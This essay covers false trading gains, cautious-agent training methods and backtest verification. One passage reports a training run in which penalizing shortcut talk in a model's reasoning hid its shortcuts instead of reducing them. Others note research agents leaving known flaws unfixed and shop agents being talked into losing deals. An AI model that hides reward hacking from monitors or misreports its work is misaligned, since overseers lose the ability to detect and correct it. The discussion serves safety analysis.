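Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) criticizes the theorem for assuming that every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, without explaining how prices form. Glosten and Milgrom describe such a process, in which the dealer adjusts the quotes after each trade. Real traders also reason less carefully than the theorem requires. Overconfident people make bets that it rules out, and whoever takes the other side can profit.

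### When Yes and No cost less than a dollar

Adverse selection requires some uncertainty about value. A Yes contract and a No contract on the same event together pay exactly a dollar, whatever the sellers know, so an agent that can buy both for a total of 97 cents makes 3 cents.

*How AI is helping retail traders exploit prediction market 'glitches'* (2026), a CoinDesk report copied by cryptonewz, describes a bot that reportedly earned nearly $150,000 this way. It made 8,894 trades in five-minute contracts on bitcoin and ether prices, with an average profit of about $16.80 a trade. The account comes from a post on X. On Polymarket, the order books for such bitcoin contracts typically hold only $5,000 to $15,000 on each side, so a large trading firm would close the gap with its own orders.

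If the bot traded on Polymarket, it probably didn't find both contracts on offer for less than a dollar at the same moment. Polymarket treats a bid of 48 cents for Yes as an offer to sell No at 52, so the two order books mirror each other. In cents, the cheapest pair costs

Yes ask + No ask = Yes ask + (100 − Yes bid) = 100 + spread

The cost of buying both Yes and No falls below a dollar only if someone bids more for Yes than someone else asks, and the exchange would match those two orders immediately. Gebele and colleagues checked 308 million messages from Polymarket's data feed over a week in May 2026. The Yes and No order books mirrored each other exactly except for 20 isolated mismatches, which the researchers attribute to the feed.

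The bot could have made a real profit, though not through arbitrage, by leaving bids of 48 cents for Yes and 49 cents for No. If both bids fill, it pays 97 cents for a pair of contracts that pays out a dollar. But bidding 49 for No is the same as offering Yes at 51, so the bot would be acting as a dealer and taking a dealer's risk. If bitcoin suddenly jumps, somebody sells it the No contract that is about to become worthless, and its bid for Yes never fills. The report doesn't explain how the bot placed its orders, so this is only one possibility.

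In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) looked for the same kind of gap in 75 million order-book snapshots from 173 basketball games. They found 37, but 30 appeared after the game had ended, when market makers had left and only stale orders remained. Investing up to $100 in each of the other seven would have made a total profit of $210.

Even those seven are doubtful. They lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, which the study treats as evidence that they survived a full cycle of data collection. But it counted a gap seen in only one snapshot as lasting until the next, and a cycle took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds. A mismatch between two requests for data would have looked the same.

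The study's 290 gaps between related contracts are more convincing, because those contracts have separate order books. For example, a bet that one team wins and a bet that the other either wins or loses by a single point can't both fail. The median return was about 1 percent. In 77 percent of these cases, the offers covered only about 15 contracts on average, for a profit of roughly 15 cents. Most of the gaps appeared near the end of a game, when prices change fast. The other party had probably set a price before the latest score and hadn't withdrawn it, so the agent would have been better informed.

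Estimates of total arbitrage profit depend heavily on which trades count as arbitrage. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) put the total at about $40 million for Polymarket, while Gebele and colleagues calculate $291,000 for the same year under stricter rules. They count only trades linked to a conversion or a complete set, and they exclude Yes–No pairs. The earlier study grouped purchases made up to about half an hour apart. If a trader bought Yes at 45 cents and then No at 50 after the price had moved, the two purchases would count as arbitrage even though the trader held a risky position in between.

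Gebele and colleagues also left out 75 conversions that seemed to earn $381,748 in seven minutes on December 12, 2025. Three addresses made all 75, and prices were close to 50 cents just before and after. The researchers suspect these were coordinated transfers, which would mean the offers were not meant for strangers. In ordinary conversions, the median profit fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to 8 cents in early 2026. More competition would explain the drop, though the mix of markets also changed.

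### Onions and gold bars

A shop that quotes a price to anyone who asks faces the same risk as a dealer, because customers will buy whatever it prices too low. Anthropic tested this in its San Francisco office with a shop run by Claudius, a modified version of its Claude model. In the first phase, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive.

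In that phase, an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, the middle of a supplier's range of 50 to 80 cents. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and one side would pay the other the difference between the fixed price and the January price. The shop would owe $60 if the January price was 80 cents and receive $60 if it was 50 cents.

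The shop would have taken on the price risk without charging for it, although the terms look fair. The 65 cents was also based on current prices rather than a forecast for January. The customer had chosen the product and the date, and anyone with a reason to expect expensive onions would have been glad to sign. Neither agent saw a problem, and they canceled the deal only after another employee told them that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, prohibits such contracts. The engineer may well have been testing the agents, but the case still shows that they accepted an unusual proposal without asking why anyone would want it. Because the shop lost nothing, the case doesn't show how much that habit could cost.

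Employees also tried to profit by buying gold bars from the shop below market value. Anthropic doesn't report whether any sale went through. Gold has a public market price, so a customer who tries to buy it from an office snack shop is probably hoping to be undercharged.

Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to act like a friend who wants to be nice. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which tended to raise its prices. Cash, the chief executive, helped less. It ran on the same model as Claudius and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the shop's better results don't show how much each change contributed.

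### Bait

Some people build false opportunities on purpose. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. *The Art of The Scam* (2019) describes honeypots, contracts with an apparent flaw that would let anyone withdraw the money the creator put in as bait. To use the flaw, the victim first has to send money. The victim gets nothing back, and the creator withdraws that money along with the bait. Anyone who can afford the bait and the fees can set up a honeypot.

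If the bait is 5 ether and the required payment is 1, the victim appears to gain 5 ether but actually loses 1. The creator expects to get the bait back, so offering a larger prize costs little more and is no evidence that the victim can collect it. The dealer in the earlier example faced informed traders 30 percent of the time, but a honeypot's victim always faces a creator who knows about the trap.

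Honeypots appeared after attackers had begun searching for contracts with real flaws, according to *A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019). They catch people who are skilled enough to notice the apparent flaw but not the trap behind it. A less capable agent might keep its money because it sees nothing to exploit, and an agent that doesn't try to take other people's funds would keep its money too. The study used a program trained to recognize honeypots, which found some that an earlier detection tool had missed.

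## Training agents to doubt

A builder can't list every stale price, leaking dataset and trap in advance, so researchers have tried to train agents to be cautious. Most of these methods rely on a warning sign the agent can compute, such as a lack of data about the action it wants to take. They work well for some false opportunities but miss others entirely.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

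Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past actions and their results. The agent can't try anything during training, which suits fields such as medicine, where the only accurate environment is real patients (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). But if the agent overestimates the value of an action that nobody in the record took, it never sees a bad result that would correct the estimate, and training pushes it towards that action.

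The usual remedy is pessimism, a learning rule that lowers value estimates where the evidence is weak. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a model of the environment on the record and let the agent practice inside it with a reduced reward:

penalized reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u estimates how wrong the model may be about that action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent has three choices, with all figures in cents per contract.

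| Action | Predicted gain | Uncertainty | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy in a thin market | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 | −30 |
| Buy in a busy market | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the agent buys in the thin market. Once λ passes about 0.86, it prefers the busy market, and above 4 it stops trading. Bayesian shrinkage can reorder options in a similar way, but it requires a prior instead of a value for λ.

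The method comes with a guarantee. If u is never smaller than the model's true error, the trained policy π̂ satisfies, for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π)

J is the value in the real environment, and ε(π) is the total discounted uncertainty π would encounter in the model. Whoever produced the record mostly took actions that the model was trained on, so their ε is small. The trained agent should therefore do about as well as they did, or better.

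The λ in the proof can be very large. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99, so a 1 percent error in the model's probabilities lowers the reward by 0.99, nearly the most the agent could receive in one step. In practice, Yu and colleagues set λ by hand and estimate u with a rule of thumb. Several neural networks each predict the next state and how widely it could vary, and u is the largest of those spreads.

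### Disagreement and the halt state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) measures uncertainty by how much four networks trained on the record disagree. It finds the largest distance between any two of their predictions for the same action, and treats the action as unknown if that distance exceeds a threshold. Taking an unknown action in the model sends the agent to HALT, a state it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step, so the agent learns to stay where the networks agree.

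*MOPO*'s penalty is milder because the agent can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. A newer variant, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends the run in an absorbing state with a reward of zero. This deters an agent only if it expected to gain by continuing. A trading agent stuck with a losing position might prefer zero reward to further losses, so its builder would want a negative reward instead.

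Researchers usually test these methods on D4RL, a benchmark that includes simulated robots learning to run and hop, where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's. MOPO beat the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 tasks. MOReL averaged 64.4 on the same 12 tasks, compared with 36.6 for MOPO. An agent trained with the penalty can also learn behavior that isn't in the record. In one test, the record showed a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the agent had to run at a 30-degree angle. With the penalty, the agent scored 2,531, higher than the best run in the record (2,312). Without the penalty, it scored 14.

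More recently, in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) report that a related method improved two existing algorithms on D4RL. Many algorithms already train two networks to estimate an action's value. The new method steers the agent towards actions that raise the lower of the two estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train physical robots from recorded data.

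### When every network has learned the same mistake

The four networks in MOReL train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they process that data. Their predictions differ where data is scarce, but if the data is wrong, they all learn the same error.

Suppose a simulator filled thousands of past orders at the last traded price, and five networks learn to predict the profit from such trades. They predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 cents. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so with λ = 1 the penalized gain is 9.9 cents, although a real buyer would lose 2 cents. In another market, a real opportunity has appeared only a few times, and the networks predict 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 cents. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so the penalized gain is 2.2 cents. The agent therefore chooses the first trade, even though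 its predicted profit is an artifact of the simulator. More data from the same simulator would only make the networks agree more closely about that trade.

The guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires u to be at least as large as the true error, and u is 0.14 while the error is 12. An ensemble's training record isn't enough to test whether that requirement is met.

Faulty scores are an even clearer case. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both MOPO and MOReL assume the reward function is known. MOPO's proof compares a real and a modeled environment with the same reward, so a mistake in the reward never counts as a difference between them. Yu and colleagues suggest predicting the reward as well as the next state, so that the penalty would also cover uncertain rewards. But if the scoring code returns a log loss of 0.0 for every solution, as in the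 Kaggle contest, every network will confidently predict 0.0 and the penalty won't catch the error.

Pessimism therefore protects well against model exploitation where the data has no coverage, but poorly against artifacts in the data itself. Training the networks on different kinds of records should help. If one network learns from last trades and predicts +10 cents, while another learns from quotes and predicts −2 cents, the 12-cent gap produces a large penalty. This works only if the quotes were recorded and the two records don't share the same fault.

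### Reading the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the possibility that the reward is wrong, and treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they had in mind. The agent then considers which other rewards would have worked just as well in that environment.

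In their formula, w stands for a possible true reward, w̃ for the one the designer wrote, and M̃ for the training environment:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

φ̃ describes the average behavior that the written reward produces in training, for example how much time a robot spends on grass. The product w·φ̃ is how good that behavior would be if w were the true reward. β is the designer's assumed skill, and Z(w) corrects for how well other written rewards would have done.

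"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid called Lavaland. The designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so a reward that punishes lava would have led to the same route as one that ignores it. An agent that uses inverse reward design therefore treats both as plausible. On a new map with lava, it plans cautiously across the plausible rewards and goes around the lava, while an agent that follows the written reward literally walks through it.

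Another Lavaland test, closer to the case of a stale price, uses two sensors whose readings match for every cell in training. On the new map, one sensor reads some cells as grass and the other reads them as targets. The literal agent goes to those cells because the written reward relies on the wrong sensor, while the cautious agent goes to a cell that both sensors read as a target.

The same reasoning could apply to trading. In busy markets, a position is worth almost the same at the last traded price as at the bid, so a designer who tests only there might use either price in the reward. The earlier purchase of 300 contracts in a thin market showed a profit of $11 at the last traded price but a loss of $16 at the best bid. If both rewards are equally plausible, the expected result is a loss of $2.50, so a smaller trade that gains $3 by both measures is better.

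This works only if the written reward led to good behavior during design. If the designer had tested the agent in thin markets and been pleased with profits that existed only at the last traded price, the method would treat such profits as the goal. The agent also needs information about which environment the designer had in mind, and a list of possible rewards that includes one close to the true reward.

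Later work has relaxed parts of this. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and the method combines them, so nobody has to find one reward that suits both busy and thin markets. But it assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent. A designer who forgets the spread will probably forget it everywhere, which makes the combined evidence look stronger than it is. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the original assumption about designers and assumes little about the possible rewards, except that the agent has a prior over them and can approximately update it. Updating is still hard when it requires working out how an agent would behave under many rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models a written reward as an approximation of one that the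 agent can't see, so theoretical work still uses the idea.

### Picking at random from the better actions

A quantilizer limits how hard the agent searches, without trying to work out what is wrong with the reward. Jessica Taylor proposed it as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. To illustrate the problem with such agents, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

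The method needs a trusted distribution, P, which gives the probability that some trusted source would take each action. A careful trader's past trades could supply one. The agent ranks these actions by apparent gain, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its trusted probability. If q is 10 percent, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under P. That follows from the closed-form definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which also covers ties at the cutoff. So if Q is the quantilizer's distribution and c(x) is a hidden cost of action x that is never negative,

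average of c under Q ≤ (1/q) × average of c under P

Suppose the trader's record contains 1,000 equally likely trades. Ten are artifacts that have the highest apparent gains but lose $20 each. The other 990 earn $1 on average, and the best 90 of those earn $4.

| Rule | Share of picks that are artifacts | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the trader at random | 1% | +$0.79 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 10% | +$1.60 |
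| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 100% | −$20.00 |
| Take the highest apparent gain | 100% | −$20.00 |

The hidden loss averages 20 cents when the agent copies the trader and $2 when q is 10 percent. This tenfold increase is the largest the bound allows, and it occurs because the artifacts are at the top of the ranking, where they usually are.

The bound applies to a single choice. If the agent quantilizes at 10 percent three steps in a row, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Jiang and Xie describe the same multiplication of probability ratios in offline evaluation and call it the "curse of horizon". Quantilizing once over whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

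*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to drawing an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. A trading log may not provide one. If the trader checked the order book before every purchase but the log lists only purchases, an agent that copies the purchases without checking is drawing from a different and more dangerous distribution. *when to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make. That is plausible for a trader who knows about bad fills, but less so for researchers who all use the same faulty backtest.

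*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) extended quantilizers to agents with a faulty reward signal, but left open how an agent could set its own cutoff as it learns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is skeptical of this approach because optimizing less strongly would probably hurt performance everywhere, including where the reward is fine, and the added safety wouldn't justify that loss. The example partly supports this concern, since without the ten artifacts, the option with the highest apparent gain would be the best choice and picking at random would only lose money.

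### Mixing real opportunities with planted false ones

A more direct approach would be to show an agent many apparent gains, some real and some false, and reward it for telling them apart. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent this way and then measured its judgment on unfamiliar kinds of artifact. Dann and colleagues come close with a game between a simulator and a policy that seeks out the simulator's errors, but the game improves the simulator rather than teaching an agent to doubt it. They also prove that finding the worst-case policy is a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. An experimenter could use such a policy to find convincing false opportunities automatically.

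The training cases should come in pairs. For example, in one case a contract last traded at 40 cents, the agent estimates it is worth 50, and a seller is offering 200 contracts at 41. In the other, the last price, estimate and news are the same, but the lowest offer is 52. The apparent edge is 10 cents in both, so the agent can't succeed by distrusting large gains or certain topics.

Each case needs a label that gives the real edge at several order sizes, the type of artifact, and the evidence that would reveal it. The agent shouldn't see the labels, which are for calculating rewards and showing which errors it makes.

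The agent's reward should be its actual result after costs, including a charge for each check, and zero if it does nothing. Suppose a real opportunity earns $4, a false one loses $6, and a check that always gives the right answer costs 50 cents. If half the opportunities are false, acting on everything loses $1 on average and checking everything earns $1.50. If only 2 percent are false, acting on everything earns $3.80 and checking everything earns $3.42. Checking everything earns more than acting on everything only when more than about 8 percent are false. An agent trained on an even mixture could learn to check far too often for a market where artifacts are rare. The share of false cases should therefore vary during training, and the agent should have some way to estimate it.

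To find out whether the agent has learned a general skill, the experimenter has to test it on types of artifact left out of training. For example, the agent could train on stale prices, thin order books and look-ahead, then be tested on mislabeled scores and offers from better-informed sellers. The test should also include unusually large real gains, like the old mutual fund prices. The experimenter should report both how many false gains the agent accepted and how many real ones it refused, because an agent can avoid every false gain by refusing everything.

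The main risk is that the agent learns what planted cases look like. If the software that creates stale prices always makes them exactly ten minutes old, the agent may learn to avoid prices that are ten minutes old, much as the image networks learned to detect grass instead of cows. It would then do well on new cases from the same software but fail on a price that is an hour old. Paired cases reduce this risk only if the same software produces both cases and they differ only in the relevant fact. It would be safer to create the test cases with different software or take them from real incidents.

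A small set of well-chosen pictures corrected most of the Waterbirds network's errors, which is some reason for optimism. But an agent whose prompt never includes the ask price can learn only from the style of the case.

### Rewarding the words instead of the action

Rewarding an agent for expressing doubt in its written reasoning could fail, as a mistake at Google shows. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, language that openly discussed shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent,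 and signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone measuring the problem by counting words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half.

The run was small and was not part of any released model's training. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

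The run penalized talk of shortcuts and didn't test rewarding doubt. The same mechanism would probably apply, because in both cases training acts on the agent's text, which the agent can change without changing what it does. An agent could learn to write "this price may be stale" before every purchase and then buy anyway. The research agents that Fei and colleagues studied already did something like this without any such reward, when they noted severe flaws in their own work and left them unfixed. If every trade came with a warning, the warnings would also no longer help anyone monitoring the agent.

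Rewarding the decisions that doubt should change, such as how much to bet or whether to run a check, is safer than rewarding expressions of doubt. An agent can also state the probability that a gain is real, and training can score that number against the outcome. With the Brier score, where lower is better, an agent that says 50 percent when the true chance is 90 percent scores 0.25 on average, compared with 0.09 if it says 90 percent. The score therefore penalizes an agent for claiming more doubt than it has. The agent's written reasoning can stay outside the reward, so that people can still learn from it.

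### What too much doubt costs

MOPO's penalty hurt performance on only one D4RL task, which involved a hopping robot. The record for that task combined an expert's runs with those of a weaker policy. Copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. Training without the penalty scored 56.0, though results varied widely between runs, and training with it scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes MOPO's failure to reach expert performance, even when the record contains it, as a common problem. MOReL, which is also pessimistic, scored 108.7 on the same task, so how an agent measures its uncertainty seems to matter as much as whether it is cautious.

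Disagreement between models can also overstate the danger of an action. Kidambi and colleagues note that their method, MOReL, may mark an action as unknown even when the model predicts its result accurately, because the agent can't confirm that accuracy from its data. The agent then avoids the action even if it is a real opportunity. Caution can't make up for missing experience either. On a simulated running task, MOReL scored 6,028 when it learned from a partly trained policy's record and 2,698 when it learned from random actions.

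In a market, the extreme result is an agent that never trades, which may be the right behavior. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises against deploying a policy when the data covers its actions poorly, at least until more data arrives. But that data never arrives if the agent is its only source. An agent that avoids thin markets records no fills there, so the next version has no thin-market trades to train on and is just as uncertain.

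Offline training gives an agent no credit for what it would learn from an action. Suppose an agent sees a suspicious gap that has a 10 percent chance of being real. A small test purchase loses $1 if the gap is false and leads to $100 of later profit if it is real, so testing is worth $9.10 on average. A pessimistic agent that scores the purchase without counting the later profit will decline. When an agent can try things and learn from the results, uncertainty is often a reason to investigate, and some training methods add a bonus for it instead of a penalty. A sensible approach for a trading agent is to penalize large bets but allow a small budget for test purchases.

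## Testing an apparent gain before acting on it

Before an agent makes a test purchase, cheaper checks can reject many false gains. A sensible procedure has five steps, each of which misses some errors that another catches. The agent states why the gain should exist and who pays for it, recomputes it from an independent source, and values it at prices someone will actually trade at. It then compares the gain with that of a strategy that has no information, and finally risks a small real trade.

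### Name the person who pays

A trading profit is usually someone else's loss. When traders profited from stale mutual fund prices, the fund's long-term investors paid. Profiting from the contract that last traded at 40 cents would have required someone still selling at 40 after the news, and there was no such seller. It takes little effort for an agent to ask who would pay for an apparent gain, and it can reject the gain if nobody could.

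The agent should explain why a gain would exist before it sees a result. Kinlay's *Agentic Workflows for Alpha Research* describes a research system in which one language model has to state the economic claim, the data and the null hypothesis (that there is no effect) before any code is written. Explanations are too easy to produce once the result is known. For *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) searched more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns and kept 95 that passed their tests. Language models then wrote several complete papers about each predictor, every one with a different theory. Novy-Marx and Velikov present this partly as a warning.

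Peer review doesn't solve this problem. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* found that published signals kept 53 percent of their original return, while mined ones kept 51 percent. Even signals whose discoverers explained the return as a reward for risk did no better than mined ones. A good explanation should therefore raise the agent's confidence only slightly. It is more useful for generating predictions that the later steps can check. For example, if the gain comes from funds that have to sell at the end of each quarter, it should disappear in mid-quarter.

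### Recompute the gain from an independent source

In Quantpedia's *Guardrails Make the Researcher*, a developer of trading agents describes using one to replicate nine published patterns in US stock returns. One strategy seemed to still work on data from 2023 to 2025, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.95. The published strategy used only stocks far below their highest price of the past year, buying the recent losers among them and shorting the recent winners. The agent had instead bought stocks near their highs that had dipped, and shorted stocks far below their highs that had jumped. Once rebuilt as published, the strategy had a significantly negative alpha in the same period.

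The developer found the error by comparing the agent's rules with the original paper. A second backtesting program running those rules would have reproduced the 1.95, because the rules were wrong. An independent recomputation therefore has to start from the original description and the raw data, not from the agent's version of either.

Raw data matters because suppliers often adjust old prices. Suppose a share costs $400 and the company later splits each share into 20. Suppliers usually divide the old price by 20 to avoid a sudden drop in the chart, so the share appears to have cost $20. Companies tend to split their shares after a large rise, so a low adjusted price is partly a sign that the stock went on to do well. The agent tested a strategy of buying low-priced stocks and shorting high-priced ones. An initial $1 grew to about $500 with adjusted prices but shrank towards zero with the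 prices investors actually saw.

One bad price can also distort a test. In another of the nine replications, the strategy picked the stock of a tiny company that had not traded for weeks, because its unchanging price made it appear to have no volatility. Then a corrupt price appeared. The basket of stocks gained 76 percent that month, which raised its growth over 27 years from about 16-fold to about 38-fold.

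A builder can measure a single rule's effect by running a backtest twice and changing only that rule. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) does this for five violations that let an agent use information or make trades that would have been unavailable at the time, keeping the data, model and costs the same. According to Wang, some violations inflate results and others barely matter. Builders can also test an apparent gain by replaying the agent's decisions with a random future or by hiding the scoring code from the agent.

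Recomputing a gain from a second source catches coding mistakes, wrong timestamps and edited prices, unless both sources share the same fault. It also doesn't catch a false gain calculated from accurate records of prices at which nobody could trade.

### Use prices somebody will honour

The next step is to recalculate the gain using the ask for purchases, the bid for sales, and the quantity available at each price. This is usually necessary even when there is a published result. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of language-model trading and found their results hard to compare, partly because they assume different execution times and costs.

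AnimateDread (2026) developed and tested a currency strategy that bet price jumps over the weekend would reverse. On bar data, which summarizes each period in a few prices, the strategy worked for all 28 currency pairs and had a t-statistic of 20 on data not used to design it. On the actual sequence of quotes, it lost money, and on two of the pairs its total gains were about half its total losses. The spread between buying and selling prices when trading opened on Sunday was as wide as the jump. Correcting for repeated testing would not have detected this problem, just as it did not detect Gençay's planted leak.

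If the exact costs are uncertain, the builder can calculate how high they could go before the profit disappears. Quantpedia describes a strategy that trades about 22 times its own value each year. Every 10 basis points of cost per dollar traded would therefore lower its annual return by about 2.2 percentage points. If it earned 6.6 percent a year before costs, it would break even at about 30 basis points.

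This step catches stale prices, wide spreads and missing depth, but not bad forecasts, quotes that disappear before the order arrives, or sellers who know more than the agent.

### Compare it with a strategy that knows nothing

A null strategy has the same opportunities as the agent but no information. It might pick random stocks on the same days or follow a fixed rule. In rta-bench-1, a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0 percent in 2026 and 67.4 percent in 2020, more than any of the language-model agents. The agents' results also varied by chance. When Wang reran a model with only the random seed changed, its return changed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

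If a simulator charges nothing for trading, the null strategy benefits as well, so comparing the agent with it removes much of the false profit. The comparison doesn't remove profit from a leak that only the agent can use. For example, an agent that sees tomorrow's price will beat every random strategy, so this step can't replace the second one.

### Three retractions

DX Research Group, whose two fleets of trading agents appeared earlier, retracted three of its own findings. The first was a "HIP-3 lag edge". Dune's *Market Data Feeds* explains that HIP-3 markets are contracts on stocks, commodities, currencies or indexes that any team can launch on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. A lag edge exists when one price moves before another, so a trader can buy the slower one. The idea was reasonable, because derivatives often react to information before the underlying market does, as Arrakis (2026)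 notes. Arrakis tested whether trading in one HIP-3 contract predicts the S&P 500 ten minutes later.

Barton and colleagues traced their version to a timestamp artifact, without giving details. This can happen when two prices move at the same moment, but one feed records the time of the trade and the other records the time the message arrived, 30 seconds later. The first market then always seems to lead by 30 seconds. Timing both feeds with one clock would have caught this, but asking who pays would not, because slow traders are plausible payers.

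The other two retracted claims each named one set of agents, defined by trading style or software edition, as the only profitable one. The group checked which days each set had traded, and both claims failed within an hour. If two sets of agents follow identical rules, but one trades mostly on days when the market rises and the other on days when it falls, the first will look more skilled, even over thousands of trades.

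For the same reason, Barton and colleagues now treat the market day as the unit of evidence, not the trade. Positions opened on the same day tend to win or lose together. If each day has m positions and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The group found that intervals that treat positions as independent were about 2.5 times too narrow, which means they understated the variance by a factor of about 6. One of its main datasets has 6,400 positions over 47 days, or about 136 a day. With that many positions a day, a correlation of only 0.04 between positions on the same day is enough to produce the factor of 6, and the 6,400 positions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

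Barton and colleagues also ran identical configurations against each other. Profits differed by about $3,500 even with character-for-character identical prompts, so they dismiss any smaller difference as noise. This is a useful minimum, but the gap was random and might be larger for another identical pair. Running several pairs would give a safer threshold. In another check, shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned an $88 loss into a $21 gain.

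Checking a result repeatedly as data arrives can also mislead. One p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Anyone who stopped at the first or third check would have reported a discovery.

### When a small real trade is worth its cost

Suppose an agent sees a possible gain of $300 and would lose $200 by acting on it at full size if it were false. A small test trade costs $10 on average. If p is the chance that the gain is real, the expected results in dollars are

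act at once: 300p − 200(1 − p)

test first, if the test is always right: 300p − 10

walk away: 0

In this example, an apparent gain has probability p of being real. Acting on it earns $300 if it is real and loses $200 if it is not, and a perfect test costs $10. If p is 30 percent, acting at once loses $50 on average, while testing first earns $80 on average. Testing beats walking away when p is above 10/300, or 3.3 percent, and beats acting at once when p is below 1 − 10/200, or 95 percent.

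Real tests are less reliable. A small trade reveals quickly whether a quote was live, but its profit reveals very little about the forecast. If a 50-cent contract has a real edge of 5 cents, it takes about 400 independent trades for the average profit to reach two standard errors above zero. Suppose, then, that four in five false gains come from dead prices, which the test catches, and the rest from bad forecasts, which it misses. Suppose also that in one of every five real cases a faster trader takes the quote, and the agent wrongly gives up. Testing is then worth

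0.8 × 300p − 0.2 × 200(1 − p) − 10 = 280p − 50

| Chance that the gain is real | Act at once | Perfect test | Imperfect test | Best choice if the test is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$150 | +$20 | −$22 | Walk away |
| 30% | −$50 | +$80 | +$34 | Test |
| 50% | +$50 | +$140 | +$90 | Test |
| 80% | +$200 | +$230 | +$174 | Act at once |

The imperfect test is the best choice when p is between about 18 and 68 percent. It adds the most value at 40 percent, where acting at once and walking away are equally good. If the real gain were $3,000 and nothing else changed, the test would beat walking away whenever p was above about 2 percent. An agent can therefore strongly doubt a huge apparent gain and still have good reason to spend $10 testing it.

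The test has to be a real trade, because a paper account like those in the second DX fleet would fill the order even if the quote were stale.

A short test also tends to miss rare losses. A strategy that gains $1 on 99 percent of trades and loses $150 on the other 1 percent loses an average of 51 cents per trade, but a test of 20 trades has an 82 percent chance of showing only gains.

### Problems that appear only at full size

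A successful small trade shows that somebody accepted a small order, but a large order can cost much more relative to its size. rta-bench-1 charges each stock order 5 basis points, plus a tenth of the overnight price gap, plus the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of normal daily volume. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2 percent, the volatility charge is 2 basis points on an order for 0.01 percent of normal daily volume and 20 basis points on an order for 1 percent. If there is no overnight gap, an apparent edge of 15 basis points becomes a profit of 8 basis points on the small order and a loss of 10 on the large one.

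The best exchange can also depend on the size of the order. A Blockworks Research comparison suggests that small orders tend to be cheaper on the crypto exchange Binance, which has narrower spreads, while large enough orders can be cheaper on Hyperliquid, which has more contracts on offer. An agent that chose its exchange using small test orders could pick the wrong one for its larger, real order.

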